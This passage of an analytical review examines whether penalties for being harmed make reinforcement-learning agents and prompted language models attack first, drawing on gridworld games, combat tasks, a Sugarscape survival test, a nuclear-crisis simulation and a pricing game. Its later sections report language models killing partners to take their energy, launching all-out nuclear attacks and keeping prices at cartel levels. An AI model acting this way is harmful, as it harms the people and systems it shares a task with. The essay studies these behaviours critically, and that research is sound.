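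The spread of attacks to times of greater abundance looks more like distrust, but a motive to guard the food supply could have produced the same change. Once other agents have learned to fire, any player nearby is more dangerous, even when there is enough food for everyone. An agent that can keep others away also gains more from leaving apples on the tree, because those apples help new ones grow.

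Perolat and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to the control described earlier, in which partners have no weapon. Throughout training, only one of the twelve agents could fire. The others could not attack it, so its attacks could not have been preemptive. It still learned to fire at the others to keep them out of one part of the map. It covered a smaller area than the unarmed agents, which generally exhausted the rest of the orchard, but it collected more apples. Agents in Harvest can therefore learn to attack without any threat of being attacked. Comparing how often this agent fired with how often each agent fired when all twelve were armed could have shown whether that threat leads to more attacks, but the comparison would have to allow for the difference in available apples.

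They also estimated how agents would score with different numbers of players using the beam. After 3,000 episodes of training, a policy that used the beam earned more than one that didn't, however many others used it. The stable outcome was for everyone to fire, although the group did best when seven players held their fire. When more than five players were not using the beam, those players earned more if another player started using it, because the lighter harvesting more than made up for their higher chance of being knocked out. Average return can therefore hide the loss from being attacked, or even make it look like a gain, so an experiment on harm penalties needs to record hits and the loss they cause separately.

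Each agent also saw itself as blue and all its rivals as red, so it couldn't recognise one that had hit it before. A hit from one rival could therefore affect how the agent treated all of them, and a harmless player couldn't build a reputation for being harmless. This is a severe form of the ambiguity the question is about.

In a separate test, Perolat and colleagues used maps divided into walled areas, where all agents could fire. The easier an area was to defend, the more unequal the rewards became, and an agent that learned early to keep others out could take the largest share for a long time. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* includes a version of Harvest with walled rooms and recommends hitting any player that emerges from the corridor into a room. This is a first strike on a player that may or may not intend to fire. But it would also benefit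 the attacker if the newcomer were unarmed and came only to collect apples.

### Aggression learned from aggressive partners

The Territory games in the same test suite have a much larger implicit penalty for being hit. Players claim resource blocks. Each block becomes active after 100 steps and then gives its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. A single hit removes a player until the end of the 1,000-step episode, and everything it owned becomes unclaimed. In Territory: Rooms, each of the nine players starts in its own room. The walls are made of resources, and players can break through by permanently destroying them.

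The designers trained agents with three learning algorithms (A3C, OPRE and V-MPO) and gave each agent only its own reward. They then placed the agents among unfamiliar aggressors without further training. The entries below are average points per tested agent.

| Agents tested in Territory: Rooms | With their training partners | Eight of them with one aggressor | One of them with eight aggressors |
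|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236 | 186 | 27 |
| OPRE | 220 | 158 | 6 |
| V-MPO | 54 | 128 | 6 |
| A3C trained in the scenario itself | – | 204 | 273 |
| Random actions | 10 | 9 | 2 |

An income of 236 points requires about 26 active resources for most of the episode. A player with that many would lose around 210 points if hit at step 200. Despite this risk, the A3C and OPRE agents earned high scores among themselves, which would be hard if they often eliminated each other. Permanent removal therefore doesn't seem to have prevented a mostly peaceful outcome. The separate rooms may largely explain this, since a player that stays at home is already away from most of its neighbours.

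The V-MPO agents faced the same rules and earned less than a quarter as much. They did better when an aggressor replaced one of them. They may have been fighting each other or been bad at claiming territory, but the scores don't show which. Chance may also have played a part, because each algorithm had only one training run in this game.

The aggressors' training is more relevant to first strikes. These agents received no reward for firing. They trained beside other agents that earned extra reward for extremely aggressive and destructive firing, and they became fairly aggressive themselves while still mainly pursuing territory. Their partners became more dangerous, but the rules for being hit and the agents' own rewards stayed the same. This corresponds to raising q while keeping L fixed. If agents can learn preemption at all, this sort of training should produce it.

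However, fighting also creates opportunities for gain. When an aggressor destroys a wall or leaves its own room, its territory becomes easier to take, and an agent that invades it leaves its own room undefended. Aggression could spread this way without any agent striking to protect itself. The designers describe the aggressors' behaviour but don't compare their firing rate with that of otherwise identical agents trained among peaceful partners. The test would be more informative if the partners' shots removed players without releasing their territory, and if the walls were indestructible but had gaps for firing through.

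The scores of agents trained among the aggressors also suggest that striking first may not be the best way to deal with them. A single A3C agent trained in that setting earned 273 points, ten times as much as an A3C agent that met the aggressors unprepared and more than agents earned among peaceful partners. For this scenario, the designers often advise invading after a battle, because the aggressors tend to fight each other and leave territory empty. The trained agent may have learned to do this, and so benefited from letting others strike first, but we can't tell from its score alone.

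*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) used the same method to produce an aggressor for Territory: Open, a map without separate rooms. The agent again received no extra reward for firing but trained beside agents that did. It learned to attack other players often and to try to take their resources. Its attempts to take resources suggest that at least some of its attacks were predatory.

The newer suite also has a scenario in which one tested agent joins eight players that do nothing. This is the closest these games come to a test with harmless partners, and hits on the inactive players would be easy to count. But inactive players don't approach or turn as an attacker might, so their behavior isn't ambiguous. Their land is also worth taking, so an agent could as easily fire at them to gain land as to protect itself.

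### Changing the partner and not the penalty

More recent experiments have also varied who plays with whom. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) counts beam use during training in CleanUp-Lite, a game where agents pick apples and clean up the dirt that stops them growing. The researchers tested two versions of their method, RQA, one cooperative and one that can switch to defection. They paired both with agents trained by PPO, the policy-gradient method used in the stag hunt experiments. The figures are averages over five runs.

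| Pairing | Beam uses in training | Successful hits |
|---|---|---|
| RQA with itself | 11,000 | 3,300 |
| Cooperative RQA with PPO | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| Switching RQA with PPO | 60,000 | 12,000 |

Agents fired more when their partner used a different learning algorithm, and the paper suggests that such pairings can be more adversarial than self-play. For the cooperative version, however, the increase in hits is uncertain because runs varied widely (6,000 ± 5,000 successful hits). The result for the switching version is clearer but less relevant, because the method led that agent to use the beam as a form of defection. Neither comparison makes the partner's intentions harder to read while keeping the partner equally dangerous.

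Agents that can learn how to treat particular partners may not need a general habit of striking first. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents in a game called Chicken Coop. The agents formed pairwise dominance relationships, and the populations ended up with 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained cycles. Most hierarchies appeared in only one population, so who dominated whom seems to have depended largely on each population's history. An experiment on first strikes should control whether agents can recognise individuals, because a penalty that leads them to attack strangers might have a smaller effect among partners they know.

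Researchers still use Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, has language models write the players' policies, but it keeps removal time fixed at 25 steps. No known study from 2025 or 2026 varies removal time alone, or varies how easily agents can be hit while holding the attacker's gain constant. For gridworlds with implicit penalties, the evidence that scarcity and the gain from excluding rivals cause attacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the victim's loss does.

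## Environments that fine agents for being hit or killed

Games that fine an agent for being hit avoid the main difficulty with Gathering, where removing a player also leaves its apples for others. But in some of the best-known of these games, a hit takes a lot of reward from the target and still leaves it free to shoot back, so firing first doesn't make an agent any safer.

### Hits that fine but don't disable

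Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added a fining beam to Harvest and a second game, Cleanup, each with five players. In Cleanup, waste collects in a river and stops apples from growing in a distant field, so somebody has to leave the apples to clean the river. Collecting an apple earns 1 point in both games. An agent that hits another with the beam loses 1 point and its target loses 50, but there is no penalty for missing.

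These environments are a poor test of whether severe penalties cause first strikes, because a strike averts almost no harm in them. An agent that expects an attack gains nothing by firing first, whether the penalty for being hit is 50 points (worth 50 apples) or 5,000, and it loses 1 point for the hit. Peaceful behavior in these games would therefore be very weak evidence about games in which a hit disables its target.

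It is also hard to establish how peaceful they are, because Hughes and colleagues don't give firing counts for ordinary learners, meaning agents trained only on their own game rewards. However, apples and fines are the only rewards in the game, and each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51 points, so a reader can calculate the number of hits by subtracting the total reward from the number of apples eaten and dividing by 51. Hughes and colleagues plot both quantities for Harvest, but they discuss the gap only for groups with envious agents, which they describe as losing huge amounts of reward to fines.

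Later papers use an open-source copy of the games in which every shot, even a miss, takes 1 point from the shooter. In *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023) report that four ordinary learners earned a combined 622 points in Harvest and five earned 471 in Cleanup. These appear to be averages per episode late in training. Twelve hits per episode would have taken about as much reward from the Harvest agents as they kept. This suggests hits were fairly rare, but it is hard to be sure without apple counts.

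Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, say that selfish agents in the open-source version can easily use the beam to keep others off the apples, but they also give no counts. Such attacks would be predatory. They would have to work indirectly, by teaching the target that eating near the shooter is dangerous, because a target that is hit stays in the game and can go on eating. Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Should I tear down this wall?*, describe a version of Harvest in which apples grow in corner rooms and players can guard their rooms with a punishment beam, which is also a use of the beam for gain.

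Random fire early in training should push agents towards avoidance. As in Gathering, an agent acting at random fires on about one step in eight, or 125 times in a 1,000-step episode. If one shot in 20 hits somebody, each agent deals and receives about six hits, losing about 6 points for those it deals and over 300 for those it receives. It could save up to 300 points by learning to keep out of other agents' way, but would save only about 6 by learning to stop firing.

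The fines also make it harder for an agent to detect that its own shots lower its score. If hits arrive at random and average six per episode, the count typically varies by two or three, which moves the agent's score by around 125 points. That noise can easily hide the 6 points the agent would save by not firing, and a larger penalty increases the noise without increasing the saving. Algorithms that credit rewards step by step should have less trouble, because the penalty for a hit arrives on the same step as the shot. An experimenter who counted shots early in training might still find more firing at a higher penalty just because agents took longer to give up firing at random, and this could look like preemption. Counting shots once the firing rate has settled would be safer.

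### Attacks that come from envy

The clearest reports of heavy firing in these games concern agents with an extra motive. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of fairness from economics, in which agent i tries to maximise

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, N is the number of players, and the sums run over the other players j. The α term, called envy, penalises the agent for earning less than others, and the β term, called guilt, penalises it for earning more. In Cleanup and Harvest, the comparison uses recent rewards, with older ones counting for less.

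Suppose one rival is 10 points ahead and the others are well behind. With five players and α = 5, the value that gave the strongest results, the gap lowers the agent's reward by 12.5 points. If the agent hits the rival, the agent loses 1 point and the rival loses 50. This closes the gap and leaves the agent 11.5 points better off, ignoring guilt, although it has gained no apples and is no safer. Envy can therefore cause attacks on a harmless partner even when the game's payoffs give the agent no reason to attack out of fear or greed.

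In a Harvest group of five, one envious agent was enough to make the group manage its apples sustainably, because it fined agents that took too many. The other four were ordinary learners that lost 50 points whenever they were hit, and they stopped over-harvesting. Hughes and colleagues suggest that in Harvest, the behaviour that avoids the policing agent may itself be cooperative. They also argue that the risk of retaliation gives policing agents a reason not to hit each other. Some of the ordinary agents may have fired back, but they would have lost a point by doing so and gained no protection.

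Envy did not help in Cleanup. An agent fined for not cleaning can move away from the agent that fined it, and the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. A harm penalty has the same limitation, since it doesn't indicate which action would be better.

Hughes and colleagues also ran a two-player test that resembles the control with a disarmed partner. The players sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player had a button that destroyed all the apples left in the richer player's room, and the richer player couldn't retaliate. Envious agents pressed the button. Ordinary learners left it alone, as their payoffs would predict, so they didn't attack when they had nothing to gain and faced no threat. A natural next step would be to give both players a button and let the first press disable the other one. This would adapt the human preemptive strike game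 to learning agents, and the experimenter could vary the number of apples at risk.

### Learning to spare unmarked players

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, come closer to counting unprovoked hits. Eight players at a time gather berries worth 4 points each, and the berries regrow so quickly that there is little competition for them. A player that hits another with the beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. One type of berry is poisonous, and in some runs eating it is taboo. When a player breaks the taboo, the others see it change colour. A player that hits this marked player receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the hit removes the mark.

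Hitting an unmarked player is not worthwhile, but unmarked players carry a working beam and fire at random early in training. The populations first learned to hit unmarked players less. They learned this fastest in runs without a taboo, where hitting another player was never worthwhile. A penalty of 35 points, equal to the reward from almost nine berries, did not lead them to strike first.

The threshold formula predicts this result for a beam that doesn't disable its target. But the 20 points an agent loses for hitting another player could explain it alone, since agents would learn to avoid that loss even if being hit carried no penalty. The counts also include retaliation against unmarked players that had just fired. The penalty for being hit was 35 points throughout, so the experiment can't show whether agents would have learned restraint faster or slower at another value.

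In runs with one taboo, some populations later went back to hitting unmarked players at a high rate, although neither the fine nor the cost had changed. Populations with an additional taboo on a harmless berry did not relapse. A correct hit earns 15 points and a mistaken one loses 20, so an agent should fire only if the player is more than 57% likely to be marked. The relapsing agents were probably misjudging their targets, because hitting an unmarked player brought no reward or protection.

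It isn't clear why the extra taboo helped. Having more marked players early on may have given agents more practice at telling them from unmarked ones. Lack of practice later in training can't be the whole explanation, because the populations with two taboos ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total and so had fewer marked players to practise on. Köster and colleagues do not identify a cause, but note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning.

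Agents also learned to avoid taboo berries, but only after other agents had become good at hitting players that ate them. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, even though the poison could lose an agent more points than the fine. The poison took effect 100 steps after the berry was eaten and reduced the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1. An agent that then ate a berry every ten steps for 500 steps would lose 150 points, over four times the fine.

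How soon a loss arrives can therefore matter more than its size. A fine arrives at the moment of the hit, whereas an agent removed from play loses reward gradually afterwards. Agents could learn different behavior from two penalties with the same total value because of timing alone. In the envy experiments, Hughes and colleagues similarly found that delaying the extra reward signal removed its benefit.

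### A beam that also freezes its target

Firing first protects an agent in the games used in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021). The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit within 50 steps, before the mark fades, takes 10 points from the target and removes it for 25 steps. An agent that normally earns 0.2 points per step would lose another 10 points over 50 steps out of action, so the fine may be only half of the total loss.

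The next table compares this beam with the others. The last column shows how likely an attack must be before firing first increases the shooter's expected reward, assuming that a hit prevents one attack, the shooter gains nothing else, and harmless partners never fire back. The figure for the open-source version is also based on one shot in five hitting, and the figure for the freezing beam on an agent collecting 0.2 points per step.

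| Beam | Cost to the shooter | Loss to the target | Does a hit stop the target from firing? | Chance of attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 per hit | 50 | No | 2% |
| Open-source Cleanup and Harvest | 1 per shot | 50 | No | 10% |
| Köster and colleagues, unmarked target | 20 per hit | 35 | No | 57% |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | One turn | 25 steps, then 10 points and 25 more steps | Yes | 1% |

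The first three percentages are hypothetical because those beams don't prevent any attacks, but they can still help in choosing a game to modify. If a hit from the original fining beam also stopped the target from firing back, a first strike would be worthwhile against a partner that attacks once in 50 encounters. With the berry game's beam, it would be worthwhile only against a partner that attacks in more than half of encounters, so an experiment with that beam would probably find few first strikes even if agents could learn them.

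The freezing beam creates good conditions for preemption, but also for predation, since a frozen rival can't collect food. Vinitsky and colleagues say that agents have reasons to fire that are unrelated to punishment, especially competition for berries and apples. Their counts combine shots fired for all these reasons. Agents also often have time to retreat from a rival in front of them, because they see nine squares ahead and the beam reaches only three, but they see only one square behind.

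Vinitsky and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about whom the agents chose to hit. They gave each agent a classifier, a network trained to predict from a single image whether the group would fire in that situation. The classifier quickly became accurate, and they suggest that the early pattern was simple, such as firing at a rival that might compete for a visible berry or at agents of a particular colour. Both patterns fit predation or habit better than preemption. A researcher could test this by giving the classifier pairs of images that differ only in whether the other agent is facing the viewer. If it predicted more shots at agents that could fire back immediately, preemption would be more plausible.

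In the main experiments, agents received extra reward for firing when their classifier predicted that the group would fire, and lost twice as much for firing when it didn't. This amplified whatever pattern random firing had produced early in training. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, and punished agents that did otherwise. A harmless agent can therefore become a regular target because others imitate early accidents, even if no agent attacks to prevent harm.

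Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifier partway through. When they let it continue, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They couldn't establish why, but they suggest that random shots may have kept hitting cooperative agents until the classifier learned to recommend punishing them, or that the classifier may have forgotten how to respond to bad behaviour once it had become rare.

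A small change to the beam would separate preemption from predation more clearly. A hit could jam the target's beam for 25 steps but leave the target free to move and eat. Firing first would then protect the shooter from harm without winning it extra food, and the experimenter could raise the fine without changing anything else.

### When giving way is safer

In Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid-crossing task, agents can avoid the penalty by giving way, while acting aggressively makes a collision more likely. The invented payoffs below show why two agents in symmetric positions can still learn different roles.

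| | Partner gives way | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 8 | 8 |
| Go straight | 10 | −50 |

Going straight is better only if the partner does so less than about 3% of the time. Early in training both agents exceed that rate, so both learn to give way more often. Once one drops below 3%, going straight becomes worthwhile for the other. As the second agent goes straight more often, the first learns more strongly to give way, and a small early difference becomes permanent. This fits the reported finding that whichever agent found the goal first became the bold one, since it already had a reason to go straight while its partner was still exploring.

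If the collision penalty rises to 500, the limit drops to 0.4%. Both agents should then become more cautious before either turns bold, and both may stay cautious for a long time because each loses only 2 points by doing so. Averaging over the two agents would hide the split between roles, so a study of penalties for interference should measure each agent separately.

A collision penalty hurts both agents when both are aggressive, so it lowers P, the payoff for mutual aggression, and reduces fear, whereas a fine for being attacked while holding back increases fear. Results on collision penalties, such as those in traffic simulations, therefore don't carry over to penalties that fall on the victims of a first strike.

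### Combat against known enemies

Most combat games tell agents which side everyone is on, so hostility is certain and an agent doesn't have to guess whether the other might be harmless. Deka and Sycara (2020), in *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, trained five guards to defend a fort against five attackers in a game called FortAttack. Any agent can kill an opponent with a laser. Their reward table gives the signs of the rewards but not the sizes:

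| Event | Guards | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A guard shoots an attacker | Shooter gains | Target loses |
| An attacker shoots a guard | Target loses | Shooter gains |
| A shot hits no opponent | Shooter loses a little | Shooter loses a little, but more than a guard would |
| All attackers are dead | Surviving guards gain a lot | Those just killed lose a lot |
| An attacker reaches the fort | Surviving guards lose a lot | That attacker gains a lot |

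In FortAttack, the guards soon learned to fire continuously in front of the fort, which killed any attacker that tried to enter. Every approaching opponent is an attacker, and the guards also earn reward for hitting it, so we would expect this behaviour whether or not being shot carries a penalty. It would have been a clear case of indiscriminate first strikes if some of the approaching agents had been harmless.

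The attackers kept approaching the fort even though they lost reward when shot. They learned to approach from several directions so that one could get past the guards, and later to draw fire on one side while a single attacker waited on the other. Reaching the fort earned a large reward, which they would have given up by retreating. Deka and Sycara report that they penalized missed shots more heavily for attackers than for guards, because otherwise the attackers always won. But that penalty discourages firing, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a penalty for being hit.

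More generally, zero-sum combat, where one side's gain is the other's loss, confounds fear with greed. Suppose a successful attack moves L points from the victim to the attacker, and mutual attack or mutual restraint moves nothing. Then R = P = 0, T = L and S = −L, so fear and greed both equal L. Raising the penalty strengthens both motives equally, so an increase in attacks can't show which was responsible. Agents may not even learn to attack under such payoffs, as Fanti's survival game showed.

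Rivalry is also a better explanation for the large effect of the penalty multiplier in Roller Champions. If a team's reward is its own gain minus m times its opponent's gain, the team ignores the opponent's score at m = 0 and plays a zero-sum game at m = 1. Above 1, it would rather stop the opponent from gaining a point than gain one itself. Changing m can turn a team from scoring to blocking without raising the penalty for an injury. Like envy, such a reward gives an agent a reason to interfere with an opponent that poses no danger to it.

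Li and colleagues built a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II in which ten agents fight a computer-controlled army of about a dozen units. Each agent is rewarded for the damage it inflicts and penalised a fixed amount if it dies. This scheme was meant to make agents protect themselves and compete for damage, in conflict with the team's interest in winning. An agent could lower its risk by staying behind its teammates, but this would leave them facing more enemy fire.

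We don't know whether the agents did so, because the researchers reported only how often the team won. Teams trained with their method, which adjusts training towards the group's total reward, won 93% of battles, compared with 69% for the next best method. The researchers kept the weight on the death penalty at 1, so we can't tell from the win rates how the penalty affected the results. A team can also lose for many reasons besides caution.

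The Medivac could provide a fairly direct test of avoidance in this task. It heals its teammates and has no attack, so it can never earn the reward for damage. Under the individual rewards, it receives nothing while it survives and a penalty if it dies. It may still learn to heal, since stronger teammates can protect it, but it might also learn to stay out of range. Recording its distance from the enemy at several penalty values would show how strongly the penalty leads an agent that cannot strike first to avoid the enemy.

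## Simulations with language-model agents

The agents described so far learned from losing reward that others could harm them. A language model can learn this from its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed throughout the simulation, so if it then attacks, no harm penalty has taught it to. Simulations with prompted models therefore test the effects of a model's earlier training, much of it on human writing. To test whether a harm penalty teaches a model to attack, researchers have to train it on the rewards it earns from the interaction.

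### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for resources. An agent spends 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the models but did not tell them to survive or give them any other goal.

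In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food on the map. A second version added one sentence to the prompt, calling the agent a player in a simulation game. In another test, the agents were instructed to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison, which the prompt described as deadly.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with the "game" sentence | Shared energy | Followed orders through the poison |
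|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Masumori and Ikegami call this a survival instinct, but the poison test is evidence against fear of death as the reason for the attacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini gave up the treasure in two thirds of trials rather than cross the poison, and they never attacked anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials, yet it always crossed the poison to get the treasure as instructed.

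The rules also made killing profitable. An agent that stays put lives for about 20 steps on its own energy, or about 40 if it kills its partner at the start. If both attack and each is equally likely to win, they live for about 20 steps on average. Fear and greed are then both worth 20 steps, as in the zero-sum combat games, and an agent would gain by killing even a partner that couldn't attack. In the published examples of their reasoning, the agents don't mention preemption either. One wrote that taking its partner's energy might be the only way to survive, which is predation. Another wrote that its partner had already attacked it, so its own attack was retaliation.

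The printed averages and standard deviations fit only six trials per condition, with GPT-4o attacking in five of six without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. If the effect is real, it weakens the survival explanation, because the sentence left the danger and the energy at stake unchanged. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the original attacks came from a genuine instinct and not from game-playing. It is equally plausible that the model played whatever role the prompt suggested, and a prompt about dying agents that can "attack and kill" suggests a violent one. The researchers saw similar behaviour with milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, so the word "kill" is probably not responsible.

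In longer simulations with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still attacked occasionally. Attacks seem to have been more common without food, but the two set-ups also differed in the number of agents and their starting energy. Neither set-up varied how much an agent lost when another attacked it.

### A nuclear crisis with a warning to strike first

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave language models a more explicit reason to preempt. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more aggressive option usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

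In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the players that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". Under the threshold formula, this is close to the strongest possible case for striking, because an attack is likely, the loss would be total, and striking first would probably avert it. A model that acted on the briefing to keep its country alive should have attacked at once.

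In one game against GPT-5.2, Gemini did launch an all-out attack on turn 4. It wrote that the window for preemptive action was closing and that its rival had issued final warnings for three turns while increasing its use of nuclear weapons. By that account the rival had already attacked, so this wasn't a preemptive strike as defined here, though it may have been an attempt to prevent something worse.

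Against Gemini, Claude began the same scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence it had was uncertain and that acting on it could start the war it wanted to prevent. Gemini then backed down too, and Claude gradually escalated and won. Given the same warning of annihilation in another game, Claude launched an all-out attack on a different opponent. The opponent's conduct seems to have mattered a good deal, although two games are too few to establish that.

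GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war in this scenario, but only because a rule sometimes replaces a nuclear move with a more extreme one. The model had chosen a final warning, one step below an attack on cities.

Payne's other scenarios allow a rough comparison of stakes. He gave each option a number that the models couldn't see, with 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war. All four scenarios below had deadlines.

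| Scenario | What the players stood to lose, according to the briefing | Turns | Highest level GPT-5.2 reached in each of two games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race | Mining rights | 15 | 450 and 725 |
| Standoff | A strategic territory | 12 | 850 and 950 |
| Regime survival | Their government and independence | 20 | 725 and 1,000 |
| First strike | Everything | 15 | 950 and 1,000 |

GPT-5.2's recorded escalation rose with the threatened loss, but accidents produced both of the 1,000s. In the regime game, GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 on the turn of the accident, less than it chose in the standoff, where its survival wasn't at stake. The scenarios also differ in much more than the size of the loss.

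Deadlines seem to explain more. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In the resource race, it struck on the last turn because it was behind and, in its words, the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It acted to avoid losing the mining rights, not out of fear of attack. Payne cautions that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of each scenario.

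No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. These options gave up ground without stopping the enemy from launching, so the result may not mean that language models prefer fighting to retreat. A gridworld agent, by contrast, is usually safer after moving out of a beam's path.

### What the models give as their reasons

Language models can explain their choices, which Q-learners can't. Payne asked each model to assess the situation and predict the enemy's next move before choosing its own. This reduces the risk that the model invented the whole assessment to fit its decision, but it still wrote its reasons for an action in the same response as the action. Payne reports mixed evidence on whether the models acted on their explanations. In its explanations, Claude treated threatening cities as its upper limit, and it never went beyond that. In games without deadlines,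 GPT-5.2 accurately described how restraint was making it lose but held back anyway.

Gemini's stated reason for launching is weak evidence of a motive because it repeats, almost word for word, Payne's statement in the briefing that "the window for preemptive action is closing rapidly". Claude's caution also had a source in the prompt. Confidence in the intelligence was high in the scenario but moderate, "with significant gaps", in a separate profile of the enemy, and Claude quoted the profile.

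In response to the charge that his Cold War setting primed the models, Payne points out that they behaved very differently from one another under the same briefings, and that each behaved consistently whichever side it played. This shows that the prompt didn't determine the outcome, but measuring the effect of the warning of annihilation would require running the same scenario without that sentence.

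Training text also makes first strikes hard to interpret. Payne suggests that the models may have absorbed Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and Masumori and Ikegami think that human writing is full of reasoning about survival. If either is right, a model can strike first by imitating patterns in its training text, without ever having lost reward for holding back. Restraint is just as hard to interpret. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human ratings, which tend to favour harmless answers.

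In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether models act in line with what they write. They had models run competing firms in a simulated market, copied a game in progress, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did match the cut. Several other models wrote about them in up to 16% of responses but did not respond to the cut. To run a similar test for first strikes, researchers could copy a game just before an attack, disarm the model's partner in one version, tell the model, and see whether it still attacks.

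### Programs written by language models

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, language models write the policies for Gathering as code, and all ten agents run the same program. After each of several rounds, the model receives the program's average reward and writes an improved version. In a second condition, it also receives scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, but is still instructed to maximise reward.

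Models given only the reward wrote elaborate combat rules. In one program, an agent fires whenever it can knock out the player in front of it, chases wounded opponents up to eight squares away, and flees when one more hit would remove it. It also fires first at any opponent within two squares, even without provocation. A model also given the extra scores wrote a program that assigns each agent the squares it can reach soonest and never fires.

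A harm penalty can't explain the difference, since a hit had the same consequences in both conditions. The reward also gave the models no reason to write combat code, because it was averaged over ten identical agents, and anything one agent gained by robbing another came out of the same total. The prompt is a more likely source of that code, because it referred to the other agents as "rivals" and included ready-made functions for aiming the beam and for an "exploitative action". In the second condition, the model also read a definition of peace as the absence of aggressive firing, which may have worked as a hint even though peace wasn't the official goal.

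It is also unclear how much the agents fought. The paper includes extracts from representative programs but does not report how often the agents fired. The map had about 120 apples that each grew back after 25 steps, so the agents together could collect at most about 4.8 per step. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs averaged 4.58 with reward alone and 4.59 with the extra scores, which leaves little room for losses from fighting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs averaged 3.47 and 3.53.

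The paper's version of Cleanup would have been a better test of harm penalties. One hit takes 50 points from the target and removes it for 25 steps, so firing first protects the shooter, which it doesn't with the original fining beam. But the published extracts cover only how the agents divide the cleaning, and it's unclear from the scores how often they hit each other. Claude's first attempts lost as much as 7.9 points per step, which could mean frequent hits, but ten agents using the cleaning beam nonstop would also lose up to 10 points per step.

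### Training against rivals that punish or cheat

Tran and Yu also trained small language models on the profits the models earned, so their results can show what a model learns from being harmed. In their pricing game, a firm that undercuts its rival takes some of the rival's customers, and the rival's lost profit is an implicit penalty for being harmed. An unprovoked price cut is the closest thing in the game to a first strike, though it doesn't disable the rival.

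Most runs trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, using a policy-gradient method called GRPO. The model played games in groups of eight, and GRPO reinforced the answers that earned more than the group's average. Before training, the model charged far more than even a monopolist would and ignored its rival. The table shows what it learned from each of three kinds of training partner, with figures from the first run for each. After training, the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself.

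| Training partner | What the agent learned | Profit beside its own copy (1 = ordinary competition) | Copy's response to a forced 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed amount to its costs | 1.05 | None |
| A rival that copies its last price | Keep its price high | 1.50 | None |
| A rival that cheats | Copy the rival's last price | 1.49 | Matches it in full |

The rival that copied the agent's last price punished every price cut one period later. In all three runs, agents that valued future profit (γ = 0.9) learned to keep their prices at about the monopoly level. An agent trained only on current profit kept undercutting until it reached the competitive price. Guaranteed retaliation therefore deterred undercutting, as the threshold formula predicts, but only for an agent trained to value future profit. The result didn't hold for a model almost three times the size,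 which learned to charge a few cents less than its rival each time. Two copies of that model drove each other below the competitive price.

The cheating rival is more relevant to first strikes because it harmed the agent without provocation. It charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all periods. The agents learned to retaliate by matching each cut after it happened and then returning to a high price. They did not learn to cut their own prices in advance, as agents wary of such cuts might have. But the test discouraged first strikes, since the rival answered any unprovoked cut by dropping to the competitive price for a period.

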